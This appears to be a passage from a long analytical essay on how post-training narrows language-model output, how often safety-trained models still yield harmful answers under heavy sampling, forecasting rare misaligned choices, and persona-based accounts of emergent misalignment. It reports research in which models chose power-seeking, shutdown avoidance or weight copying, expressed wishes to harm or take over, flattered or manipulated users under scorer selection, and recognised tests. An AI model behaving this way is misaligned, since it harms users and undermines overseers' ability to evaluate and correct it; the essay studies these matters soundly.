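Newer models have the same problem. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) let models such as Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6 choose freely between options. On several tasks about social identity, nearly all the models settled on one option. When the options were "Yes", "No" and "Maybe", they tended to choose "Maybe".

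### Is the lost variety mostly error?

A defender of neutral competence can reply that most of the missing answers were wrong, and no sensible scorer would have picked them. Yu and colleagues found some support for this. In all 12 trained models they compared, token entropy was higher in failed answers than in successful ones, so turning failures into successes lowers entropy by itself. But the trained models also used a somewhat narrower range of correct strategies than the base model, in every case where Yu and colleagues could measure that range.

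Karouzos and colleagues estimated the proportions. They measured diversity among all 16 answers, then among the correct ones only, and asked how much of the loss remained:

| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 83% |
| School and competition mathematics | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | Under 10% |

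So the reply is mostly right about code but mostly wrong about following instructions. In mathematics, removing errors accounts for around two-fifths of the loss of diversity.

The narrowing among correct answers also reduces the benefit of majority voting. On a set of algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and a Think model with its reasoning switched off were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and a majority vote over 16 samples raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for the Think model. Since both started from the same accuracy, the RL-Zero model's larger gain can't be due to having more room to improve.

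A deeper weakness of the reply is that an answer counts as an error only relative to an objective. A teacher writing a multiple-choice test, for example, needs wrong answers that will tempt pupils. On a typical GSM8K problem, the base model's 16 samples contain seven or eight wrong answers, and the Think model's contain about one. Training has removed most of the material that the teacher's scorer would reward. The teacher can ask for tempting mistakes directly, and a capable model may produce good ones, but then the prompt has supplied the new objective.

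It is unclear how the reply applies to tasks with no correct answer. Judges strongly preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's, so the narrower range came with better writing. A publisher who wants good stories benefits, but one who wants a kind of story that the demonstrations lacked has to look through many polished stories of other kinds.

### Asking for alternatives

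Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't restore the lost diversity. Their main evidence is that switching off the Think models' reasoning left the answers about as uniform as before on most tasks. Summarization was an exception, with the diversity of summaries on one dataset doubling from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. But switching off reasoning also badly damaged summary quality overall.

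Other changes at the time of use work better. *Verbalized Sampling* replaces a request such as "Tell me a joke about coffee" with a request for five jokes and their probabilities. Its tests used commercial and open models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The table gives the diversity of meaning on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
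| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

The full method raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and, in one comparison, recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Most of the gain came from asking for a list, especially with jokes, where a plain list produced nearly nine-tenths of it. Asking for answers with probabilities below a threshold raised diversity further. Larger models gained more from the method than smaller ones.

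Asking for five varied replies in one prompt is the best answer to the worry about diversity, because the request doesn't mention any particular objective. The counselling service, the productivity firm or anyone else could use the same prompt, and the scorer would again choose among the replies. The model conditions each reply on the earlier ones, so it can avoid repeating itself. An answer that it almost never gives when sampled separately may therefore appear regularly as the third or fourth reply.

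The recovery is only partial, however. Springer and colleagues tried two similar requests, one for several stories at once and one for brainstorming before writing, and both left instruction-tuned models much less diverse than their base versions. The variety that returns is also limited to answers the post-trained model will still write. *Verbalized Sampling* reports no loss of safety, which suggests that the method doesn't bring back the answers that safety training suppressed.

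### Training that keeps more variety

Developers can also prevent some of the loss. Springer and colleagues put a short description of topic, genre and characters before each document in pretraining. Fine-tuning then trains the model to follow a given description, but not to choose one. When the model is later used, it first generates a description, with close to the variety it had after pretraining, and then writes a polished answer to match. On the story test, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model.

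GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. For every answer that scores above a threshold, they substitute

R(z) + β·(log p₀(z) − log p₀(y))

where z is one good answer chosen as a reference. The added term exactly offsets the starting model's preference for some good answers over others, so all of them have the same probability at the optimum. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs learned to give both about equally often. On open-ended questions, the better version of the method produced 4.6 functionally distinct answers on average, against 4.0 for GRPO, although a measure based on embeddings showed no improvement.

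Neither remedy makes a generator neutral. The descriptions preserve the pretraining text's range of topics, along with its leanings. The altered reward equalises only the answers that the old reward already rated as good. If a new scorer rates highly answers that fell below that threshold, the method supplies no more of them than before.

### Which objectives can a scorer still serve?

The loss of diversity least limits objectives about expression. Wording stayed varied in the Olmo models even where meaning converged, so a score for brevity, vocabulary or rhythm should still distinguish between outputs. The loss also has little effect on objectives that need a single correct answer. All the Olmo models solved at least 94% of GSM8K problems within 16 attempts, although their correct answers were nearly identical.

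The loss of diversity most limits objectives that call for a minority opinion, an unusual plot or a different strategy, because they depend on the variation in meaning that training reduces. Asking for a list helps when the model can name the alternatives briefly, as it can with jokes or survey answers. It is less clear that a model could list five very different business plans and carry out each one equally well.

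Some objectives, such as simulating an electorate, need a balance of answers. If 100 samples all express the same opinion, no scoring method can select a balanced set from them, but a description of the distribution of opinions can supply the proportions.

These limits break the condition of equal sample count, but the cause may not be that the model prefers one purpose to another. A preference for typical outputs would make an obscure charity's slogan as hard to sample as an obscure fraudster's. To separate the two explanations, testers would have to choose matched pairs of purposes that are also equally uncommon in the training text.

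## How often do safety-trained models produce what they were trained to avoid?

Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, and the assistants usually do. This training can make harmful answers rare but not impossible, because softmax gives every answer a nonzero probability. A single refusal doesn't show how rare they have become. The difference matters because best-of-N sampling can easily produce an answer with a probability of one in a thousand, but will almost never produce one with a probability of one in a trillion.

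### One answer against ten thousand

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small, safety-trained open models. The requests were not worded to get around the training. For each request, the researchers generated one greedy answer, always choosing the most likely token, and then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1. A small language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers that scored 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

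| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 5 requests when sampled once per request, and to about 232 when sampled 10,000 times. In a separate run on 100 of the requests, it gave a harmful answer to 11% within 100 samples. The typical request therefore needed between 100 and 10,000 samples. Goal B's probability of one in 10,000 in the earlier two-goal example is comparable to the probability of a harmful answer to some of these requests.

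If a request produced no harmful answer in 10,000 samples, the chance of one in any given sample could still be as high as about 0.03%.

Researchers can estimate how often a model gives harmful answers, even when they are too rare to count, by sampling from a second model that gives them more often and weighting each answer by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. With 500 samples, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Their estimate for Phi-4 on one request was 5 × 10⁻¹². At that rate, someone who made the request a billion times a day would wait 200 days, on average, for a harmful answer. The rate is too low to check by counting, but if the estimate is even roughly right, training has removed harmful answers to that request for all practical purposes.

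That figure applies to one wording of the request. Ordinary paraphrases that weren't meant to defeat the training often changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude. A model can therefore give an answer rarely in response to one prompt and almost never in response to another with the same meaning.

The study also didn't sample the base versions of these models, so it doesn't show how much of the rarity of these answers comes from safety training. If a base model complied half the time, training would have to lower the log-odds of complying by 9.2 nats to reach a rate of one in 10,000, and by 26 nats to reach the Phi-4 figure.

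### Could the judge be producing these results?

Sampling 10,000 answers per request will turn up the judge's mistakes as well as the model's. Suppose a model always refuses, and the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000. By the usual sampling formula, 63% of requests would have at least one flagged answer. That share would stay below 5% only if the judge wrongly flagged no more than about one refusal in 195,000.

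The requests and the judge both come from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). The judge's average score was 0.035 on answers that people had rated completely harmless. That average is low, but as many as one in 21 of those answers could have scored 0.75. More recent tests are also favourable, but not precise enough. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), the judge matched human labels 89.5% of the time on one dataset and 93.0% on another, with one of the lowest false-positive rates on both. But even the best judge tested wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless answers in the first dataset. Such datasets contain many borderline answers, whereas most of the 10,000 samples are probably plain refusals, which are much easier to recognise.

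In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people re-rated 6,642 answers that the same judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they considered 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only about 22% of the flags were right. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but its description of the ratings fits the counts.) Many of the answers came from deliberate attacks on the models, which can produce strange text, so the judge may do better on answers to plain requests. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers before concluding that a model has complied. If each flag independently had that chance of being right, ten flags would include at least one truly harmful answer 91% of the time. Mistakes about the same request probably aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower.

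The table gives a partial check on the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flagged refusals from all five models at the same rate, the result for Olmo-3-7B would limit that rate to about one in 50,000 answers. False alarms could then account for at most 17.9% of requests for any model, compared with the 74.0% flagged for Llama-3.1-8B. The assumption is doubtful, since models refuse in different styles and the judge may misclassify some styles more often. Still, isolated mistakes can't easily explain the 11% of requests that produced a flagged answer within 100 samples, because those requests should produce many more flagged answers within 10,000.

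A smaller study suggests that real variation and judging errors both occur. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sampled answers to 876 harmful requests from four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times per request. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full answers. But two judges agreed on only 89.1% of the answers they both labelled. Even at temperature zero, where repeated answers should be nearly identical, the answers to 5% to 12% of requests changed category, and Larsen traced some of those changes to the judge alone.

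A correctly flagged answer may also be useless. Souly and colleagues designed their score to reward specific and convincing information as well as willingness to answer, which makes it stricter than a check for refusals. But a small judge can't reliably assess whether instructions would work. The human ratings in *A Coin Flip for Safety* didn't settle this either, because raters were told to count an answer as harmful if it was an attempt to comply, even if its content was wrong.

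### Reachable at unequal cost

For many of these requests, the results support reachability. Safety training left some probability on answers developers wanted to prevent, and a few thousand samples were often enough to find one. The exact percentages are uncertain because the judge may have made errors, but only a very unfavourable pattern of errors could explain all of them.

The same results are evidence that harmful answers take more samples to produce than harmless ones of similar difficulty. Souly and colleagues chose requests that moderately capable models could answer and that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so difficulty is a poor explanation for thousands of failures. The smallest model in the table also produced flagged answers to nearly every request, while larger models produced far fewer. But the benchmark doesn't pair each request with a comparable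 harmless one, so the results don't show how many times more samples the harmful ones need.

A scorer that rewarded a forbidden goal would also need far more samples for some goals than for others. In Larsen's breakdown by topic, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers fell in any one category for 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material. This happened with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Training may have been less consistent about copyright, where the line between acceptable and forbidden answers is harder to draw.

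These findings give little evidence about whether a model can work as well for a goal it disfavours as for one it favours, because a test that stops at the first flagged answer doesn't measure how good the work is.

### Forecasting what a small test misses

A developer who tests a few hundred prompts can't directly observe what will happen across millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict this using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For each test prompt, they measure the probability, however small, that the model's answer shows an unwanted behaviour. They then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest one among many more prompts.

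The prediction depends on a regularity in the extremes. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n

−log Q(n) ≈ c·n^(−k)

where c and k are positive constants fitted to the test results. Suppose Q is e⁻¹⁰, or 0.005%, for one prompt in 100, and e⁻⁷, or 0.09%, for one in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk to 0.7 of its size, so the next tenfold step should bring it to 4.9, and the one after that to about 3.4. The worst prompt in 100,000 would then produce the behaviour about 3% of the time, though no prompt in the small test came close.

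The researchers tried this on two kinds of behaviour. For one, giving instructions for making dangerous substances, they tested Claude 3 and 3.5 models and two base models. In most of these tests they measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, because estimating the probability of any useful answer takes far more computing.

The other was choosing misaligned actions. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts that set up Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine, with various personalities. They gave it questions with two options, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere. The table compares their forecasts with those from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities instead of extrapolating from the extremes.

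| Forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances, worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous substances, share of prompts above a threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Misaligned actions, worst prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions, share of prompts above a threshold | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50. That average includes some very large misses, since 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten. The extreme-value method also underestimated the worst prompt less often than the simpler method, 34% of the time compared with 72%.

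The small errors for the worst prompt in the misaligned-action tests make the method look more accurate than it is, because some test sets already contained a prompt that made the model favour the misaligned option. In test sets without such a prompt, the average error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the simpler method. When the researchers averaged over groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it does when it can act.

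Jones and colleagues forecast results for at most a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, and always drew both sets from the same source. Even with these limits, the results show why the absence of a behaviour in a test of 1,000 prompts is weak evidence that training has removed it. In the tests on misaligned actions, the prompts that produced the behaviour were descriptions of ordinary assistants, not attacks.

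### Do larger models do the same?

The models that Angell and colleagues sampled are small, answer without reasoning first and are far behind the 2026 frontier. The best evidence on larger models comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which reports how often four versions of GPT-5 produced forbidden content in real ChatGPT conversations. The figures are rates per 100,000 replies for some categories of that content.

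| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Forbidden answers were rare in all four versions but didn't disappear, and newer versions weren't consistently better. A language model did the grading here too, so a false-positive rate of a few in 100,000 could account for the lowest figures.

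These rates can't be compared with the small models' rates because these cover all replies, including the great majority in which nobody asked for anything forbidden. GPT-5.4's rate would mean that it complied about 4% of the time if one message in 100 had sought hateful content, and 39% if only one in 1,000 had. A test of equal difficulty needs the chance of success for each request, which these figures don't provide.

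OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also tests a way to forecast such rates. The researchers took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply and counted the unwanted replies. The median error was a factor of 1.5, although one forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The company doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

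The 10,000-sample test might not settle the question for a frontier model, because such models often recognise tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from a test or from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. A model that recognised a list of harmful requests as a test might refuse more consistently than in ordinary use.

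Rare-event methods work on large commercial models. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of rare behaviour in models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations, using only the text of the replies (*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*). But the behaviour they measured in those two models was writing far too much, which has little to do with the purposes an answer serves.

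## Does choosing among samples amount to choosing among simulated characters?

One theory of language models holds that a model writes each answer in the voice of some character, usually a helpful assistant but occasionally a less scrupulous one. If a model refuses a request 9,999 times and complies once, it may have written the compliant answer as a different character. A scorer that rewards compliance would then be selecting characters as well as answers.

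This matters to the argument about goals because simulated characters have their own goals. A new scorer might be selecting a character who already has the right goal, rather than adding a goal to competence that had none.

### A predictor that can imitate anyone

The theory grew out of the simulator picture of language models, which *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) traces to the pseudonymous writer janus in 2022, among others. In this picture, a network trained to predict text is like the laws of physics, and the characters in the text are like the things that obey those laws. Physics applies equally to a burglar and the police officer chasing him, and a model can likewise continue the speeches of two politicians who want opposite things. Each politician has goals, at least in the sense that a character in a novel does, but the program that computes the next word needn't share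 them.

The picture includes a *prediction orthogonality thesis*, that a model trained for prediction can simulate agents with any objective and any degree of skill up to the limit of its own power. The argument is that if the ordinary orthogonality thesis is true, such agents could exist, and a good enough predictor could work out what any of them would do next. Repeating this amounts to simulating the agent. A better predictor can still simulate less skilled agents, just as a chess master can foresee a beginner's blunders.

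The thesis is about what a predictor can do, so it supports little more than the claim that a given character can be reached, and it sets no minimum on how often that character appears. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* points out that base models don't give all characters equal weight, so characters can be rare, just like the value systems discussed earlier.

### The persona selection model

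Marks and colleagues extend the picture from base models to assistants. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate a large cast of personas, including real people, fictional characters and the AIs of science fiction. The assistant that users talk to is another such character, the Assistant. Post-training then acts as evidence about what the Assistant is like. After training on a prompt x and a response y, the weight of each hypothesis c about the Assistant becomes

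p(c | x, y) ∝ p(c)·p(y | c, x)

Hypotheses gain weight if they predicted the response and lose weight if they didn't. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the content of a conversation can affect which version of the Assistant replies. Marks and colleagues don't claim this explains everything an assistant does, and they accept that post-training can teach new skills.

Their most striking evidence is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task causes bad behaviour far outside it. Betley and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned models to answer coding requests with insecure code. In unrelated conversations, the models then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the training on four models, with secure code as a control. They asked each model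 eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and GPT-4o scored the answers' alignment from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered every score by at least 25 points. Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the two Qwen scores, so part of their drop came from fine-tuning in general.

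The persona selection model explains why training a language model on insecure code makes it behave badly in other conversations too. Someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's program is probably not a competent, well-meaning assistant, and may be malicious, subversive or sarcastic. Training on the code makes the language model more likely to simulate such characters, even when the conversation isn't about code.

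A weakness of this explanation is that it could also have fit the opposite result. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so the explanation would have seemed to fit just as well if the models had merely become sloppy. It would be harder to make it fit opposite results in other experiments. For example, a model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were in the nineteenth century, and stated that the United States had 38 states.

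Inoculation prompting is even better evidence because it changes only the context. When researchers fine-tune a model on the same insecure code but reword the prompts so that the user asks for it, the model doesn't become broadly misaligned. Suppose a malicious programmer leaves a security hole in half of their programs, and a well-meaning programmer does so in 1%. An unrequested hole then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 50. If the user requested the hole, both programmers would include it, so the odds wouldn't change.

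Other evidence comes from a network's internal activity, which researchers can break into features. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that researchers can turn up or down to strengthen or suppress the misalignment. According to Marks and colleagues, the same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. *Persona Features* also reports that references to a "bad boy" persona sometimes appeared in the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini after reinforcement learning that rewarded insecure code.

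In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) amplified single features in previously well-behaved open models, which made up to 62% of the models' answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found many stories of villains and domination. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when models were fine-tuned only on third-person stories about human characters, the Assistant took on some of the characters' traits. These results would be surprising if post-training built the Assistant from nothing.

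### What a selected reply implies about its writer

The same reasoning applies when a scorer selects replies and nobody trains anything. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan and asks for an opinion. An honest helper, a flatterer or a manipulator might be writing the reply, and the scorer passes replies that the user is likely to approve of. If character c has weight p(c) and passes with probability a_c, then

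p(c | passed) = p(c)·a_c / Σ_c′ p(c′)·a_c′

Multiplying weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 by passing chances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 gives 0.09, 0.045 and 0.008, which add up to 0.143. Dividing each product by this total gives the probabilities after one selection. If the generator continues from the selected reply and the scorer selects again, those probabilities become the weights for the next round.

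| Character | At the start | Chance of passing | After one selection | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest helper | 90% | 0.1 | 63% | 24% | 5% |
| Flatterer | 9% | 0.5 | 31% | 59% | 65% |
| Manipulator | 1% | 0.8 | 6% | 17% | 30% |

The scorer measures approval, which manipulators are good at getting, so selection favors them even though nobody asked for manipulation. Each selection adds log(0.8/0.1), or 2.1 nats, to the log-odds of the manipulator over the helper. This is added to the generator's initial log-odds, as in the tilted distribution.

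The figures for two and three selections depend on two assumptions. One is that the same character persists through the text. If each reply came from a new character drawn at the original odds, the figures for every selected reply would be 63%, 31% and 6%.

The other assumption is that a reply reveals nothing about its writer except that it passed. If every reply instead fully identified its writer, the first selection would commit the generator to one character, who would be the helper 63% of the time. The scorer would then choose among that character's replies, drawing more until one passed, and the odds would stay at 63%, 31% and 6%. The drift toward the manipulator continues only while either the helper or the manipulator could have written the replies.

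Real text probably lies between these extremes. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) describes a classifier for identifying which of 43 assigned personas had written a post or comment. It was right 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for guessing, and 50.8% of the time when limited to text by Google's Gemma. A single post therefore reveals a good deal about a character, but often not enough to identify it.

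### Finished answers and steps that stay in the text

In ordinary best-of-N, nothing carries over between unrelated requests, so a user who sends three gets the odds produced by a single selection each time. The odds shift further only when the scorer's earlier choices become part of the generator's input, as in guided decoding, a search that feeds winning attempts back into the prompt, or a chat where a scorer picks every reply.

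This can make a very rare character reachable with far less sampling. Suppose post-training had cut the manipulator's weight to one in a million, and ignore the flatterer. Getting one finished answer from the manipulator would take about a million samples. Under the same two assumptions, seven selections within a single text, each from about ten drafts, would make the manipulator more likely than the helper.

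An experiment with prompts supports the basic arithmetic but suggests that evidence builds up more slowly. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered questions as someone with a trait such as narcissism or moral nihilism would. As the examples accumulated, the chance that the model's next answer would match the trait rose slowly, then sharply, then levelled off. The researchers expressed the log-odds of the persona as a starting value plus the evidence from the examples. This formula's predictions for held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

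In their model, the evidence from N examples grows in proportion to N^(1−α), which is slower than N. If the exponent were, say, ½, three selections would count as about 1.7, and the business-plan case would end at 33% helper, 54% flatterer and 13% manipulator. The researchers supplied their examples themselves, whereas in the business-plan case a scorer picks them from the generator's drafts. This difference should have little effect on the output, because the generator works from the text wherever it came from.

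In a much larger experiment, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025) had language models try to change British adults' political opinions in real conversations. In some conditions, the model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With two Llama models, this moved opinions by an extra 2.32 percentage points on average, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points.

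Accuracy fell, as the business-plan example would suggest, but only by two points. Conversations lasted seven turns on average, and seven selections in the example would bring the manipulator to 75%, so the fall seems too small to reflect a manipulator taking over. The prompts had also told every model to be persuasive, so by the logic of inoculation prompting, a persuasive reply was weak evidence of bad character.

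Hackenburg and colleagues offer an explanation based on factual claims rather than characters. Replies with more factual claims were more persuasive, and selection raised the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive, which suggests that the inaccuracy was a by-product. With commercial models, selection added only 0.63 points of persuasion on average. The researchers suggest that those models' replies may have been too similar for the reward model's selection to make much difference.

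### Can a system have a goal that none of its characters has?

If all of a system's goals belonged to characters, changing the scorer could only change which character's goals the system served. That premise is disputed, and Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about what lies behind the Assistant.

On the *operating system* view, the network is a neutral engine that runs a simulation, and every goal belongs to a character in that simulation. On the *shoggoth* view, named after an alien creature in horror fiction, the network has its own aims and plays the Assistant only to serve them. A scorer choosing among samples would then be choosing among roles played by the same network with the same aims.

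The *router* view, which lies in between, is that post-training might produce a simple mechanism that decides which character the model plays. Marks and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to keep users engaged. It might learn to keep several personalities available, estimate how bored the user is, and switch personality when boredom gets too high. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of the personalities cared about it.

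Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles the matter. Post-trained models usually continue text outside a chat much as base models do, which counts against a powerful hidden agent. But in the coin-toss experiment, the Assistant's preferences affected text in the user's voice, which counts against the strictest operating-system view. So does the fact that Claude Sonnet 4.5 changes the subject every time it receives the opening of a list of instructions for making anthrax with no chat formatting. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* adds that post-trained models, unlike base models, can recognise text they generated, so the Assistant may be more than one character among many.

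A generator with an external scorer works much like a router, whatever is true inside the network. For example, Marks and colleagues describe a model that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob for that subject, in which case no character lies because Bob really doesn't know.

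An external scorer could do the same thing without any training, by drawing replies from both characters and rejecting every one that mentioned a result from 2024. Users would then hear only from Bob, who sincerely doesn't know the answer, even though the system could have given it to them. A test for dishonesty in the characters might find none, because the deception lies in how the replies are selected.

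Marks and colleagues expect a router that forms during training to be crude, with a goal that developers could predict from the training. An external scorer can be more sophisticated, such as a proof checker or a large language model, and a developer can replace it at any time. It can still choose only from the characters the generator produces, and the generator determines how often each one appears among the samples. Within that limit, the system as a whole can pursue a goal that no character holds, and the argument from construction depends on this possibility.

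### Skill and luck

Many samples differ in ways unrelated to character. If the same careful mathematician writes 16 drafts of a proof and one avoids an algebra mistake, a proof checker will pick that draft, but the mathematician's aims don't change. Similarly, we can explain how AlphaEvolve placed 112 points on a grid, in a problem about isosceles triangles, without imagining a character who cares about the problem.

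*R²A* (2026) expresses the distinction in a formula. With slightly simplified notation, the probability of a response y to a task x, given a description d of the persona wanted, is

π(y | x, d) = ∫ q(z | x, d)·P(y | x, z) dz

where q covers the selection of a persona state z and P covers its realisation, meaning what the model writes once it is in that state. Reranking can act on either part. If all characters pass at the same rate, the odds between them don't change, and the scorer has selected only for realisation.

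In the business-plan example, requiring a reply that passes moves the output by log(1/0.143), or about 1.9 nats. Changed odds between characters account for only 0.27 nats of that, or 14%. The rest comes from selecting, within each character, the replies the user would like. After three selections in one text, the total is 4.1 nats and the characters' share is 53%. So even when characters differ eightfold in their chance of passing, a single selection is mostly a choice among replies the same character could give. The choice between characters accounts for most of the shift only when selections build on each other.

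A character may also have less influence over what happens than its description suggests. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned books and scripts into simulated worlds in which language models play the characters. At each decision, they compared the character's action with what the same model did without the persona. In three cases out of four, the model's default was already something the persona would accept. Where the two differed, the model's default was to hold back when the persona would have pressed on. So even if a scorer found a manipulative character, that character might be rather timid.

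### Evidence from training may not apply to reranking

Most of the evidence for persona selection comes from experiments that changed a model's weights, which reranking does not do. Applying those results to reranking would be risky even if they were clear, and the usual interpretation of them now faces a serious challenge.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, in 12 combinations of model and data. They tested the models on 822 prompts from real chatbot users and measured how far the original model's internal activity on each prompt was from its average activity on the training prompts. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with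 −0.07 before fine-tuning. The pattern did not appear when the researchers instead told a model to play an evil character.

Form mattered as well as distance. Rewriting bad advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average, although the content was the same. Li and colleagues also tried to reduce misalignment in a model they had trained on bad medical advice. They removed a direction in its internal activity that they associated with misalignment in another model, trained on insecure code, but the first model became more misaligned. They conclude that this kind of training has local effects and doesn't switch the model to an evil persona.

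A character who is villainous mainly in conversations that resemble the training data is a weaker kind of character and less useful for making predictions, even if, as a defender can reply, the persona selection model doesn't require a single character for all contexts. If selection within a text has similarly local effects, flattery about business plans might carry over to feedback on the user's novel but not to answers to questions about tax.

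Training also differs from choosing a character because, on Costa and Vicente's account, harmful training damages the available characters as well as changing which one plays the Assistant. They had four models answer a questionnaire on moral attitudes while playing 100 personas. GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before further training, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code. In all four models, repeated answers by the same persona also became much less consistent after training on insecure code, though training on secure code produced most of the same drop.

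Reranking can't do that kind of damage, because the weights stay the same. In this respect, it is closer to a pure choice among characters than training is. Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring answers, as in rejection sampling, would lose this advantage.

Bigelow and colleagues changed a persona through the prompt alone, which provides part of the missing evidence. A more direct test would use a scorer to pick the most pleasing reply for several turns, then switch it off and ask the model about something else. If selection had changed the character, a single reply sampled without the scorer should be more manipulative than one from a conversation in which the earlier replies had been picked at random.

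### Agency outside any character

The persona selection model may also describe future systems less well than past ones, because reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters to draw on. For example, networks that started from random weights, with no human games to copy, have learned to play chess and Go better than any person.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect language models to be different. First, if post-training mostly elicits abilities the model already has, there is little room for new goals to form. Second, because developers mostly train assistants to act as a helpful, knowledgeable person might, adapting an existing character is the easiest way for training to succeed. They compare this to evolution, which reshaped the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

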